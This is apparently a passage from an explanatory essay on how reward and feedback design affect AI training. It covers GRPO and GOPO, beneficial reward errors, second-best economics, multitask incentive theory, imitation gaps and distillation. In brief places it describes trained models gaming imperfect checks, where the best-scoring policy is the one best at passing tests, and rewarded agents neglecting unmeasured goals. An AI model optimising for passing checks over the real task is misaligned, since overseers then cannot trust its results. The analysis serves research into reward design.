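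Multiplying every score by a constant to fix the problem made no difference in preliminary tests, and it amplifies the noise in the training signal. The problem also depends on how the reward model is used. If a developer leaves the language model unchanged, generates several answers and keeps the best, only the ranking of those answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the right choice.

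Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, bring rankings into training itself. They compare their method with GRPO, a common form of training that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and computes, for each one,

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose three answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.90. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.73, −0.68 and +1.41, so it hardly distinguishes the first two. GOPO uses only their ranking and assigns −2, 0 and +2. On summarising and chat tasks, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters got higher rewards when trained with GOPO than with GRPO, and reached comparable quality in fewer steps.

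Small gaps between scores therefore need not slow training, as long as the ranking is reliable. But part of GOPO's speed may come from larger updates. With eight answers per prompt, as in these experiments, its squared advantages are on average 1.7 times as large as GRPO's. Ranking also cannot help when every answer gets the same score.

### When a wrong score helps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the challenge to outcome scoring by proving that some wrong scores can make the true reward rise faster than correct ones do.

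Suppose a language model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise. Their true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. In the simplest version of policy gradient, the push towards each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average. The excellent answer gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one gets 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as much. The model therefore starts to write the mediocre answer nearly every time, and the excellent one becomes even rarer.

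If the mediocre answer instead gets a false score of −1, the average falls to −0.98, the push towards the excellent answer rises to about 0.020, and the push towards the mediocre one becomes slightly negative. Shang and colleagues prove that the false score can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that answers have no features in common. If the mediocre and excellent answers are alike, learning one can help with learning the other.

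They found a similar effect in a real language model, which had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One scoring scheme gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing score could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work well. There were exceptions, including some where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing score failed.

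Giving mediocre work a falsely low score is a kind of fitted feedback, and it carries the same risk. In the gamble, the mediocre answer is the safe action. Marking it as bad helps an agent that can master the follow-up with practice, but an agent that can never master the follow-up loses its best option. Anyone who wants to speed up learning this way has to know which kind of agent they have, and outcome scoring was attractive mainly because it didn't require knowing that.

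There is also no good way yet to predict which scores will work well for training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and tested a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to affect training. For instance, ranking a worse answer above a better one matters little if the worse answer still scores below the language model's average, because training will make that answer less likely anyway. The new measure usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

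### Rare successes, dangerous trials and results nobody can check

On difficult tasks, an agent often has no success to learn from. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that GRPO gets no training signal from a pass-or-fail score when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. With eight attempts and a 50% success rate, the group contains both right and wrong answers 99% of the time. At a 1% success rate, that happens only 8% of the time, and at 0.1%, less than 1% of the time.

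*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines what happens when a small model continues training on 190 maths problems selected because 512 of its attempts had shown no variation in score. The advantages vanished and the penalty for drifting from the starting model dominated the updates, so training kept the model close to its starting point and taught it nothing new. Scores for individual steps could supply the missing signal, but someone would have to choose the standard for judging them.

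Trials can also be dangerous. SARSA learns to stay away from the cliff only because the agent sometimes falls off it, which is acceptable in a simulation but not with an expensive robot or a live power grid. Trials can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action gains 1 point 999 times in 1,000 and loses 10,000 points the other time, for an average of about −9. An agent that tries it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the loss, and it would then favor the action because every trial gained a point. A labeler who knows about the danger can warn the agent without waiting for an accident.

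The argument also depends on scoring the true result. Shang and colleagues point out that even supposedly verifiable rewards are often imperfect. Automatic checks of maths answers usually ignore the reasoning and can misread the answer, and software tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. The highest-scoring reachable policy is then the one that is best at passing the checks. For a research plan or a piece of legal advice, the true result may not be known for years, if ever, so a labeler has to judge how well it is likely to turn out, which again requires assumptions about whoever will carry it out.

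Outcome scoring therefore handles limits on what an agent can represent or carry out better than it handles limits on what training can find. A robot with a worn gripper and plenty of safe practice will usually learn from its scores which plans to avoid. The scores are less helpful to an agent that errs 95% of the time on the follow-up, because its early scores are the same whether its network is too small for the task or it lacks practice. In both cases they steer it towards playing safe, which is the best it can do only if the network is too small.

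## When is it safe to improve behaviour one part at a time?

The clumsy gambler gets into trouble because its two choices interact. The risk is worth taking only if the agent handles the follow-up well. When behaviours don't interact this way, a labeler can judge each one by the ideal standard without knowing the agent's limits. How far feedback based on the ideal can go wrong therefore depends on how often and how strongly the parts of good behaviour interact.

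### Separable and interacting behaviour

Suppose behaviour has n parts, and xᵢ is the agent's choice in part i. The value is additive if it is a sum with one term for each part:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

The constraints are independent if the agent can pick each xᵢ from its own set of options, whatever it does elsewhere. When both conditions hold, the problem is separable, and the best total is the sum of the best parts:

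max V = max V₁(x₁) + … + max Vₙ(xₙ)

A limit that removes some of the options for x₁ changes only the first term. The ideal choice in every other part stays right.

When an AI assistant translates a menu for one user and adds up an invoice for another, the two tasks are almost independent. Unreliable arithmetic doesn't change which translation is best, so a labeler can grade the translation by the ideal standard.

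Now suppose a coding agent clears out old files. Removing a file that nobody needs is worth 1, and removing one that somebody needs costs 50. Asking the user first costs 0.5 and prevents mistakes. If a share p of the files that the agent picks are in fact needed, the average value per file is

deleting at once: (1 − p) − 50p = 1 − 51p

asking first: (1 − p) − 0.5 = 0.5 − p

A flawless agent should delete at once, but an agent that is wrong about more than 1% of files should ask.

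| | Asks first | Deletes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about 3% of files | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Never wrong | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The size of the interaction between two changes is

V(both) − V(only the first) − V(only the second) + V(neither)

This quantity is zero when the value is additive. Here it is 1.00 + 0.53 − 0.50 + 0.47 = 1.50, and for boldness and skill in the gamble it is 12.

Improving one part at a time can be safe even when the parts interact. Wiens describes a patient who takes two medicines that strengthen each other, where more of either is always better up to one ounce. A patient who can get only half an ounce of one should still take the full ounce of the other. Deleting files without asking is different because its effect can change from a gain to a loss. It gains 0.50 per file for a flawless agent but loses 1.00 per file for one that is wrong 3% of the time.

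Additive value does not make it safe to improve behaviour one part at a time unless the constraints on the parts are also independent. In reinforcement learning, the return is by definition a sum of rewards, but the gambler's choices still interact because the first choice determines which rewards are available later.

*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) shows that a shared budget can also link the parts. In its example, three goods draw on the same resources, and welfare is the sum of a separate term for each good. If the second good carries a fixed tax of 100%, the ideal rule for the third good is still no tax, but removing any tax of up to 61% on it lowers welfare.

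Lipsey concludes that following ideal rules piecemeal "can be seriously harmful", but his table gives the taxes at which harm begins, not the amount of harm. His figures fit a model in which each term is the cube root of the quantity consumed. In that model, the best tax on the third good is 26%, and it raises welfare by only 0.3% compared with no tax. Following the rule therefore does little harm in this case, even though it moves the tax in the wrong direction.

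Additivity also preserves some of the ideal conditions in an economy like this. If there were a fourth good, the third and fourth should still have equal taxes, because the broken condition involves only the first two.

### An ideal rule that survives

Economists have found important cases where an ideal rule stays right even though the economy as a whole is not ideal. The best known is in Diamond and Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). Ideally, a government would redistribute income with lump-sum taxes, which do not depend on what people do. In practice it has to tax goods, so buyers pay more than the goods cost to make, which breaks one of the conditions for efficiency.

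Production is efficient if nobody could make more of one good without making less of another. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that an economy with one fixed distortion should still keep production efficient, as long as the government sets its taxes on goods optimally. Lipsey and Lancaster's result had seemed to imply the opposite, as Hammond (2000) points out in *Reassessing the Diamond/Mirrlees Efficiency Theorem*.

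Their argument starts by supposing that the best plan leaves some resources idle. Slightly cutting the price of a good that some people buy and nobody sells, such as electricity, would then make its buyers better off and nobody worse off. Demand would change only a little, so the idle resources could cover the difference. The original plan was therefore not the best one.

One consequence is that the government should not tax goods that firms sell to each other. A tax on the steel in cars raises car prices, but it also pushes carmakers towards inferior materials. A tax on cars could raise the same money without that waste.

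The proof assumes that the government can tax every good at any rate, that demand changes smoothly with prices, and that there are no untaxed profits, which would let changes in production affect people's incomes directly. Hammond shows that the result can hold without some of the original assumptions, for example when people buy goods that come only in whole units.

In the gamble, skill is the nearest counterpart because more skill never lowers the return, while more boldness can. This suggests improving an agent's competence first and then reconsidering how boldly it should act, though this is only an analogy.

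It also has a limit, which Diamond and Mirrlees illustrate with a counterexample in which the government's preferences differ from those of the only consumer. The best plan may waste resources on purpose, because the prices needed to use them all would lead the consumer to choose things the government values less. Similarly, making an AI more competent is unsafe if it pursues the wrong goal.

Gauthier and Laroque (2009), in *Separability and public finance*, explain why ideal rules survive in several other problems. In their basic case, a person's utility has the form

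U(V(c), ℓ, n)

where c is the goods the person consumes, ℓ is their work and n is their productivity, which the government cannot observe. Goods affect the decision to work only through the single number V. The government can therefore provide each person's V with as few resources as possible and leave their reasons for working unchanged. Taxes that distort the choice between goods only add waste, provided that the government can adjust its income tax freely.

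The result fails if people of different productivity have different tastes that the government cannot observe. Gauthier and Laroque give an example with two people, each of whom likes only one of two goods. A tax that raises the price of the productive person's favourite good stops that person from giving up work to live on the other's income. This tax makes the ideal outcome possible, although it would be pure waste under separability.

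*Incentive separability* (2023) brings results of this kind and the production efficiency theorem into one framework. For an AI trainer, these results suggest a weaker condition than full separability. If an agent's search tool affects its work only through the relevance of the documents it retrieves, the trainer can maximize relevance without knowing the agent's other weaknesses. This no longer holds if more relevant documents are also longer and the agent loses track of long texts.

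### When nobody knows how the parts interact

A trainer may suspect that two behaviours interact but not know how. Economists have debated the equivalent problem for decades. In 1977 Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a "third-best" theory for policymakers who cannot calculate the second best, and concluded that those who know very little should follow the ideal rules.

Let x be how far a policy departs from the ideal rule in one market, and let m be the best departure, given the distortions elsewhere. Suppose that welfare is −(x − m)², and that m is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Average welfare is then

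−½(x − 1)² − ½(x + 1)² = −x² − 1

This is highest at x = 0, so the policymaker should follow the ideal rule. The argument depends on the curve being concave, meaning that each further step away from the peak causes a larger loss than the last. A step in the wrong direction then loses more than the same step in the right direction gains.

Lipsey replies that no real policymaker starts from an ideal economy in which something has just gone wrong. On this view, a policymaker who doesn't know which way to move a policy is justified in leaving it where it is. Suppose the policy is currently at x = 3, and the policymaker knows only that m is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Average welfare is then −(x − 3)² − 1, so the best policy is to stay at 3.

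Both calculations are correct. They differ because Ng assumes that the best policy is equally likely to be on either side of the ideal rule, while Lipsey assumes that it is equally likely to be on either side of the current policy. In Lipsey and Ng, *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, each accepts that the other's theory is formally correct. Lipsey still holds that Ng's rule applies only where the ideal rule is already in force, while Ng holds that it applies whether or not the ideal rule is in force.

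Lipsey also disputes that the curve is concave everywhere. As a tax on peanuts rises, people eventually stop buying them and the damage stops growing, so the curve must eventually flatten out. If it stayed concave, a high enough peanut tax could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. Where the curve is flattening, a small change in an unknown direction can be worth trying. In Lipsey's example, though, this happens only when the tax on the third good passes about 135%, far above the best tax of 26%. He leaves open whether the flattening matters at more ordinary settings.

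The two economists disagree less about practical cases. Ng would tax a factory's smoke according to the damage it does, even without knowing every effect on the rest of the economy. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey agrees that the factory should pay, because everyone knows that less smoke would be better. Ng explains in *Theory of Third Best* that he never meant to refute the theorem of the second best.

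A labeler's ignorance is usually more like the factory case than like Ng's two equally likely directions, because an agent can differ from a flawless one only by making more mistakes. Suppose the file-clearing agent's error rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5%. On average, deleting at once is then worth −0.275 per file, and asking first is worth 0.475. The labeler can therefore tell that the agent should ask without knowing its error rate. Under Ng's theory, policymakers may likewise depart from the ideal rule once they have some idea of the right direction. Lipsey's default would be no better than the ideal rule if the agent already deletes without asking.

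### Closeness in what matters

Schwarz's suggestion that closeness to the ideal is a good guide, if we measure it in things that are valuable for their own sake, assumes that these basic goods do not interact. He suspects that quantities which do interact are usually means to something else. If he is right, total value is a sum with a term for each basic good:

V = V₁(X₁) + … + Vₙ(Xₙ)

The suggestion also assumes that more of each good is always better. Someone may have to accept less of one good to get more of another, but should otherwise try to get as much of each as possible.

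Whether the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose the ideal has 10 units of each of two goods, and value is their total. One option has 10 and 4, for a total of 14, and another has 6.5 of each, for a total of 13. The first is better, but the second is closer to the ideal in straight-line distance (4.9 units against 6). The first is closer if one instead adds up the shortfalls, but that is the same as comparing total value. The claim that the best option is the closest then becomes true almost by definition, and it no longer helps anyone find the best option.

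Basic goods may also interact. In Wiens's imaginary societies, for example, a complete lack of freedom, equality or security makes the others worthless. Someone who finds such interaction plausible will reject Schwarz's starting point. But even if Schwarz is right about basic goods, labelers mostly judge actions, which can interact even when rewards are simply added together. His argument therefore does not show that a labeler can safely judge each action by the ideal.

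### When the evaluator is the one with limits

The same problem arises when the obstacle is not something the agent cannot do, but something the evaluator cannot see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for good scores may lead teachers to neglect what the tests leave out. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe their results as variations on the theme of second best.

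In their model, an agent divides its effort between tasks. Let t₁ be effort on a measured task and t₂ effort on an unmeasured one. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each. C(t₁, t₂) is the agent's own cost of effort, and subscripts on C show how quickly the cost of extra effort rises. The best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

bonus = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

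The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the benefit of the extra measured effort minus the benefit of the unmeasured effort given up. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. A noisy measure makes pay unpredictable, which is a reason to base less of the pay on that measure.

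If C₁₂ is zero, effort on one task does not change how hard the other is, and the employer can set each bonus separately. If C₁₂ is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the bonus for the measured task should be larger than that task alone would justify.

Suppose an hour on basic skills is worth 4 and an hour on creative thinking is worth 6. The teacher's cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

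The negative terms represent the teacher's enjoyment of the work, which is why the teacher does some teaching without a bonus. For this cost, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½. If the measurement has no noise, the best bonus for basic skills is 4 − 6 × ½ = 1.

| Bonus per hour | Hours on basic skills | Hours on creative thinking | Value of the teaching minus the teacher's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 64.0 |
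| 1 for basic skills | 5.3 | 3.3 | 64.7 |
| 4 for basic skills | 9.3 | 1.3 | 58.7 |
| 4 for basic skills, 6 for creative thinking | 5.3 | 9.3 | 82.7 |

If the school could measure both tasks, it should pay the full value of each hour, and the bonus for basic skills would be 4. When it cannot reward creative thinking, paying a bonus of 4 is worse than paying none. If creative thinking were worth 10 an hour, the formula would give a bonus of −1, so the school would do best to slightly discourage measured work.

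Sometimes the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who can move attention freely between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and careful work, which the homeowner cannot. If the job is worthless without careful work, any bonus for punctuality will draw all the builder's attention away from that work, so a fixed fee is best even if the builder does not mind risk.

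There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople than to use independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory but does not test it directly, because firms choose between employees and agents for many reasons.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this research to AI. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every circumstance and courts cannot check every action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, and that designers should expect this.

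The paper's example of the multitask problem is a self-driving car. It is easy to reward the car for a fast journey without speeding or crashes, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. If the reward for a fast journey is as strong as it would be in an ideal design, the car may stop making room for others. A weaker reward may be better, and for some tasks the designer should leave an easily measured result out of the reward altogether.

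Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a different remedy from economics, selling the business to the agent so that it bears all the consequences of its choices. For an AI, this would mean basing the reward on broader results. A system that tags photographs could be scored on the network's reputation and growth as well as on its tags. This is a form of outcome scoring, and it works only as far as the broader measures capture what people value.

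These arguments rely on analogy, without experiments. A teacher has limited hours and finds extra work tiring, but an AI doesn't find work tiring in the ordinary sense. The formula therefore applies to an AI only if something else makes its tasks compete, such as a limit on time, answer length or what its network can learn. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could do the same by training separate models, which would remove the competition within a single network.

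### Testing two behaviours for interaction

The most direct way for a trainer to answer these questions is to build the four versions of the agent in the file-clearing table (with neither change, with each change alone, and with both) and compare their true results, not the marks that labelers gave them. The interaction formula shows how strongly the changes depend on each other, but it is more important to know whether either change helps when the other is present and hurts when it is absent, or the reverse.

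Estimating the interaction takes a fair amount of data, because the formula combines four averages and each has its own error. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, then 400 attempts per version give the estimated interaction a standard error of 2 × 10 / √400 = 1. That is precise enough to detect an interaction of 12, but not one of 1. The trainer should also repeat each training run, since two runs with the same feedback can produce different agents.

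Another test takes less compute because it needs no new training. The trainer has the agent finish the task many times after each of two actions, then has a more reliable agent finish from the same situations. If one agent gets better results after the first action and the other after the second, the better choice depends on the agent's skill at the later steps, as it does in the gamble.

Neither test will detect when rewarding one behaviour damages another that nobody scores. To check for this, the trainer can reward one behaviour a little more strongly and have people carefully examine a sample of the agent's other work before and after. In the teacher example, a bonus of 1 adds 1.33 hours of basic skills and removes 0.67 hours of creative thinking, a loss of half an hour for each hour gained. That ratio is C₁₂/C₂₂ in the bonus formula. A trainer who can estimate it and knows roughly how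 much each behaviour matters can tell whether the reward is already too strong.

The results hold only for the agent tested. The file-clearing agent should ask before deleting when its error rate is 3%, but once further training brings the rate below 1%, the same test would favour deleting without asking.

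## Do expert examples and step scores mislead weaker learners?

Much of the feedback developers use comes from people or models more capable than the learner. Experts provide examples to copy, and strong models write solutions or score individual steps. If feedback suited to a more capable agent does damage outside invented examples, we should see that damage here.

### Copying an expert who can see more

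Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a door at one end, ten steps away. The door is equally likely to be at either end. An expert can see the door from anywhere and walks straight to it. The learner sees only one square ahead, but it remembers where it has been.

The learner should pick a direction and keep going. After nine steps it can see the last square. Half the time the door is there, one step away. Otherwise the learner turns round and walks 19 steps to the other end. The search takes 9 + ½ × (1 + 19) = 19 steps on average.

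Now suppose the learner wanders while the expert points towards the door at every step, and training makes the learner copy the expert. From any square in the middle, the expert points left in half the attempts and right in the other half, and the learner cannot tell which kind of attempt it is in. The closest it can come to copying is to step left or right at random. On average, a random walk takes 9² = 81 steps to come within sight of an end, and the learner then needs 10 more. The expert's advice was always right, but the learner that copies it takes 91 steps, nearly five times as many as one that searches.

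The corridor is a version of an example from Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. The "imitation gap" is the difference between the expert's policy and the one that a copying learner ends up with. They prove that, with enough capacity and training, the learner's policy is an average:

copied policy(a | o) = average of expert policy(a | s), over all situations s that look like o to the learner

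The expert's knowledge would do no harm if it were used to give each step an ideal score and training added up those scores over each whole attempt. If each step loses 1 point, a step towards the door has an ideal advantage of 0 and a step away from it has −2. Searching then totals −9 on average and the random walk −81, so training favours searching. Copying does harm because it rewards each step for matching the expert's, regardless of what the whole attempt achieves.

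In a harsher example from the same paper, one door opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The learner should enter the code, but copying the expert makes it choose among the other doors at random. With four doors, its average reward is then −0.67. When Weihs and colleagues ran a version of this task, imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and the usual combinations of the two scored −0.17.

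The paper's own method scored 1. It trains a second output of the network only to copy the expert, and uses this output to find where copying is possible. The learner imitates the expert where this output matches the expert closely, and learns from rewards elsewhere.

The researchers designed that task to expose the problem, so their results in simulated buildings are better evidence. When the agent had to reach given coordinates, imitation succeeded 77% of the time, rewards alone 79% and the adaptive method 88%. When it had to find a type of object, which requires searching, imitation succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 32% for rewards alone and 30% for the adaptive method. In a separate grid world, learners did almost as well as possible when the expert could see exactly as far as they could. Their performance fell sharply when the expert could see even slightly further, although the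 largest differences in sight did not always lead to the worst performance.

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies experts whose extra information lets them outperform any learner without it. The paper sets out conditions that such an expert must meet for its advice alone to lead a learner to the best policy the learner can achieve. For other cases, it proposes a method that also uses the task's rewards. This method beat several alternatives in grid worlds and a 3D video game.

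Another remedy is to change the expert so that the demonstrations fit the learner. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hide some task information from the human demonstrators, who then have to explore as the learner will. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (2021) trains the expert and the learner together, so that the expert adapts to what the learner can see.

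### Who finishes the attempt?

An expert can also help by finishing what the learner starts. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied tasks such as parsing, in which a program reads a sentence from left to right and decides which word each word depends on. To judge a decision, their method tries each option, has either the expert or the learner finish parsing the sentence, and counts the errors.

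In the safe-or-risky gamble, the risky action is worth 10 if a flawless teacher finishes and −2 if the clumsy learner does. Q-learning and SARSA differ in much the same way. Chang and colleagues prove that if the teacher is not ideal, or the learner cannot represent the teacher's policy, scoring actions by how the teacher would finish can leave the learner with a policy far worse than one it could reach by changing a single decision.

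Relying on the learner's continuation has a different drawback, because it makes no use of the teacher and so turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues also prove that a learner that improves one decision at a time may need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even to reach a policy that no single change would improve.

They compromise by tossing a coin for each trial to decide who finishes. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained parser attached correctly.

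| Teacher's quality | Teacher finishes | Coin decides | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Even with a perfect teacher, the learner could not match it and got about 9% of words wrong. Yet judging the learner's decisions by the teacher's flawless continuation worked slightly better than the coin and much better than judging them by the learner's own. The ideal standard did no visible harm here, and the damage came from poor teachers. Parsing may contain few decisions like the gamble, where a later mistake makes a good option worse than the alternative.

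The coin would not protect every agent. With it, the gamble's average value for an agent with error rate p is ½ × 10 + ½ × (10 − 20p) = 10 − 10p. This is positive unless the agent always errs, so the feedback would favor the risk even for agents that will never master the follow-up. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), which adapts the method to language models, replaces the coin with a schedule that uses the teacher's continuation for a set number of training rounds and then switches to the learner's. In the gamble, this would encourage the agent to practice first and afterwards score the gamble using its actual error rate.

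Accuracy also depends on who chooses the situations in which the learner practises. It fell from 90.7% to 87.2% when the perfect teacher both chose the situations and finished the parses. The learner then saw only situations that a perfect parser would reach, so it never practised recovering from its own mistakes.

### Small language models and strong teachers

In a common form of distillation, developers train a small language model, the student, on solutions written by a larger one, the teacher. The teacher has no hidden information, but it can keep a long argument consistent and notice its own errors, which the student may be unable to do.

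In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared training on short solutions with training on long ones that included doubts, checks and changes of approach. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks for some of the Qwen students.

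| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | **19.5** | 16.9 | **20.4** |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | **34.2** | 32.2 | **33.0** |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | **43.4** | **39.7** | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | **48.9** | 47.2 | **48.9** | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | **73.0** | 59.3 | **59.5** | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. The Llama family showed the same pattern. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, and only the smallest students clearly did better with the small teacher. Mixing one long solution with every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. *MI-Distillation* (2026) extends the idea by generating solutions from blends of a short-answer and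 a long-answer model, then choosing those that are both informative and learnable for a particular student.

Long reasoning looks like the riskier choice here, because it helps only if the student can complete it. A student that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time and 300 steps only 5% of the time.

### Limits, style or too little data?

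The pattern could also arise because the students had too few examples to learn an unfamiliar way of working, or because they copied its style without its substance. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through the Valley* by training nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions.

Even a model with 14 billion parameters fell from 50% accuracy to 45% after training on 8,000 examples, about as many as Li and colleagues used. With 16,000, it did much better than before training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 32,000 examples to pass its original score. For these two models, the early harm came from too little data. But a 0.5-billion model fell from 14% to 11% after all 220,000 examples, and a 1-billion model fell from 24% to 15%. These two results are the best evidence of a real capacity limit, although more training might have helped. Luo and colleagues compared each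 model with its own score before training, not with the score of a copy trained on as many short solutions, so short solutions might still be better for some of the models that recovered.

Part of the early damage occurred because the Qwen models learned to write "wait" before they learned to find the error. After 8,000 examples, the share of their answers that included reflection had risen from under 5% to about 75%, but accuracy had fallen. On simple arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. With more examples, the answers became shorter and more accurate.

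Missing knowledge may matter as well. Li and colleagues found that small models specialised in maths coped better with long solutions and large teachers than general models of the same size. (Training a model on facts it does not know causes a related problem, which the next section takes up.)

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated Li and colleagues' experiments and also compared the students' scores with their scores before training, which the original had not done. Most students did worse after training, whichever solutions they learned from. Many of the original comparisons therefore show which solutions lowered scores less rather than which ones taught the students more.

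Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removes one of a strong teacher's main advantages. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students, and let each teacher contribute every problem it had solved. Training now helped on most tasks. Of the tasks where it helped, eight of eleven showed signs that small students learned better from the smaller teacher, but only two of ten showed a similar advantage for short solutions. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, students of every size did at least as well with the more accurate one.

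The accurate teachers' advantage came mainly from supplying more examples. On the two tasks where they supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, most of the advantage disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number. These are mostly single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the task counts are rough. Even so, rejecting a much stronger teacher because the student is small is probably a mistake. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the small-model gap as established, which is fair for the smallest models but too simple for the rest.

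### Teachers that mark the student's own attempts

A student that only copies finished solutions gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer. At each position, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. In one common form, the penalty at each position is

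sum over tokens a of π_student(a) × log [π_student(a) / π_teacher(a)]

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The marks show what the teacher would write next, so they carry the same risk as an expert's advice in the corridor.

A strong teacher's feedback also works less well once the student has made a mistake. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found that when the text so far contained an error, training brought the student closer to the teacher without making it more accurate than an untrained copy. Earlier successes had mostly involved attempts that were correct so far. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) found that a strong teacher's marks become less useful later in a weak student's attempt, and that stopping them at the right point works better than marking the whole attempt.

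The strongest teacher is not always the best one for a weaker student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with four different teachers, and the teacher with the highest scores was the least effective. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its marks separated the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared how well different teachers' signals point training in a useful direction. A 0.6-billion-parameter student got its best signal from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution, while on one of the tests a 1.7-billion-parameter student got its best signal from an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

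In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student. The two have the same abilities and differ only in the information they are given, so this is a clean test of the imitation gap in language models. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with access to the solution rescued 77% of failed attempts, while the student rescued 37%. The student isn't given the solution, so at best it can match an average of what the teacher would do with different solutions, as in the corridor example.

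*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher of this kind may teach nothing. Suppose a student has to write ten identical digits, either all 0s or all 1s. At first it chooses each digit at random and succeeds 0.2% of the time. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position, so a teacher following its own advice always succeeds. But to the student, each recommendation is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so training changes nothing. The student could have succeeded every time by repeating its first digit. Its only relevant limit is that it doesn't know what the teacher knows.

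Hidden information can also remove useful habits. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review that connects Weihs and colleagues' work with these experiments, points out that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. A student that copies this teacher may stop checking its work, even though it still needs to. But hidden information does not explain everything about self-distillation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem helped the student more than showing the teacher only the correct answer.

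None of this makes on-policy distillation harmful in general. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that it raised every student's single-attempt accuracy, though smaller students stayed further below their teacher. After training, no student's single-attempt accuracy matched what it had achieved with many attempts before training, and the range of problems each student could solve at all barely changed. The teacher mostly made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve.

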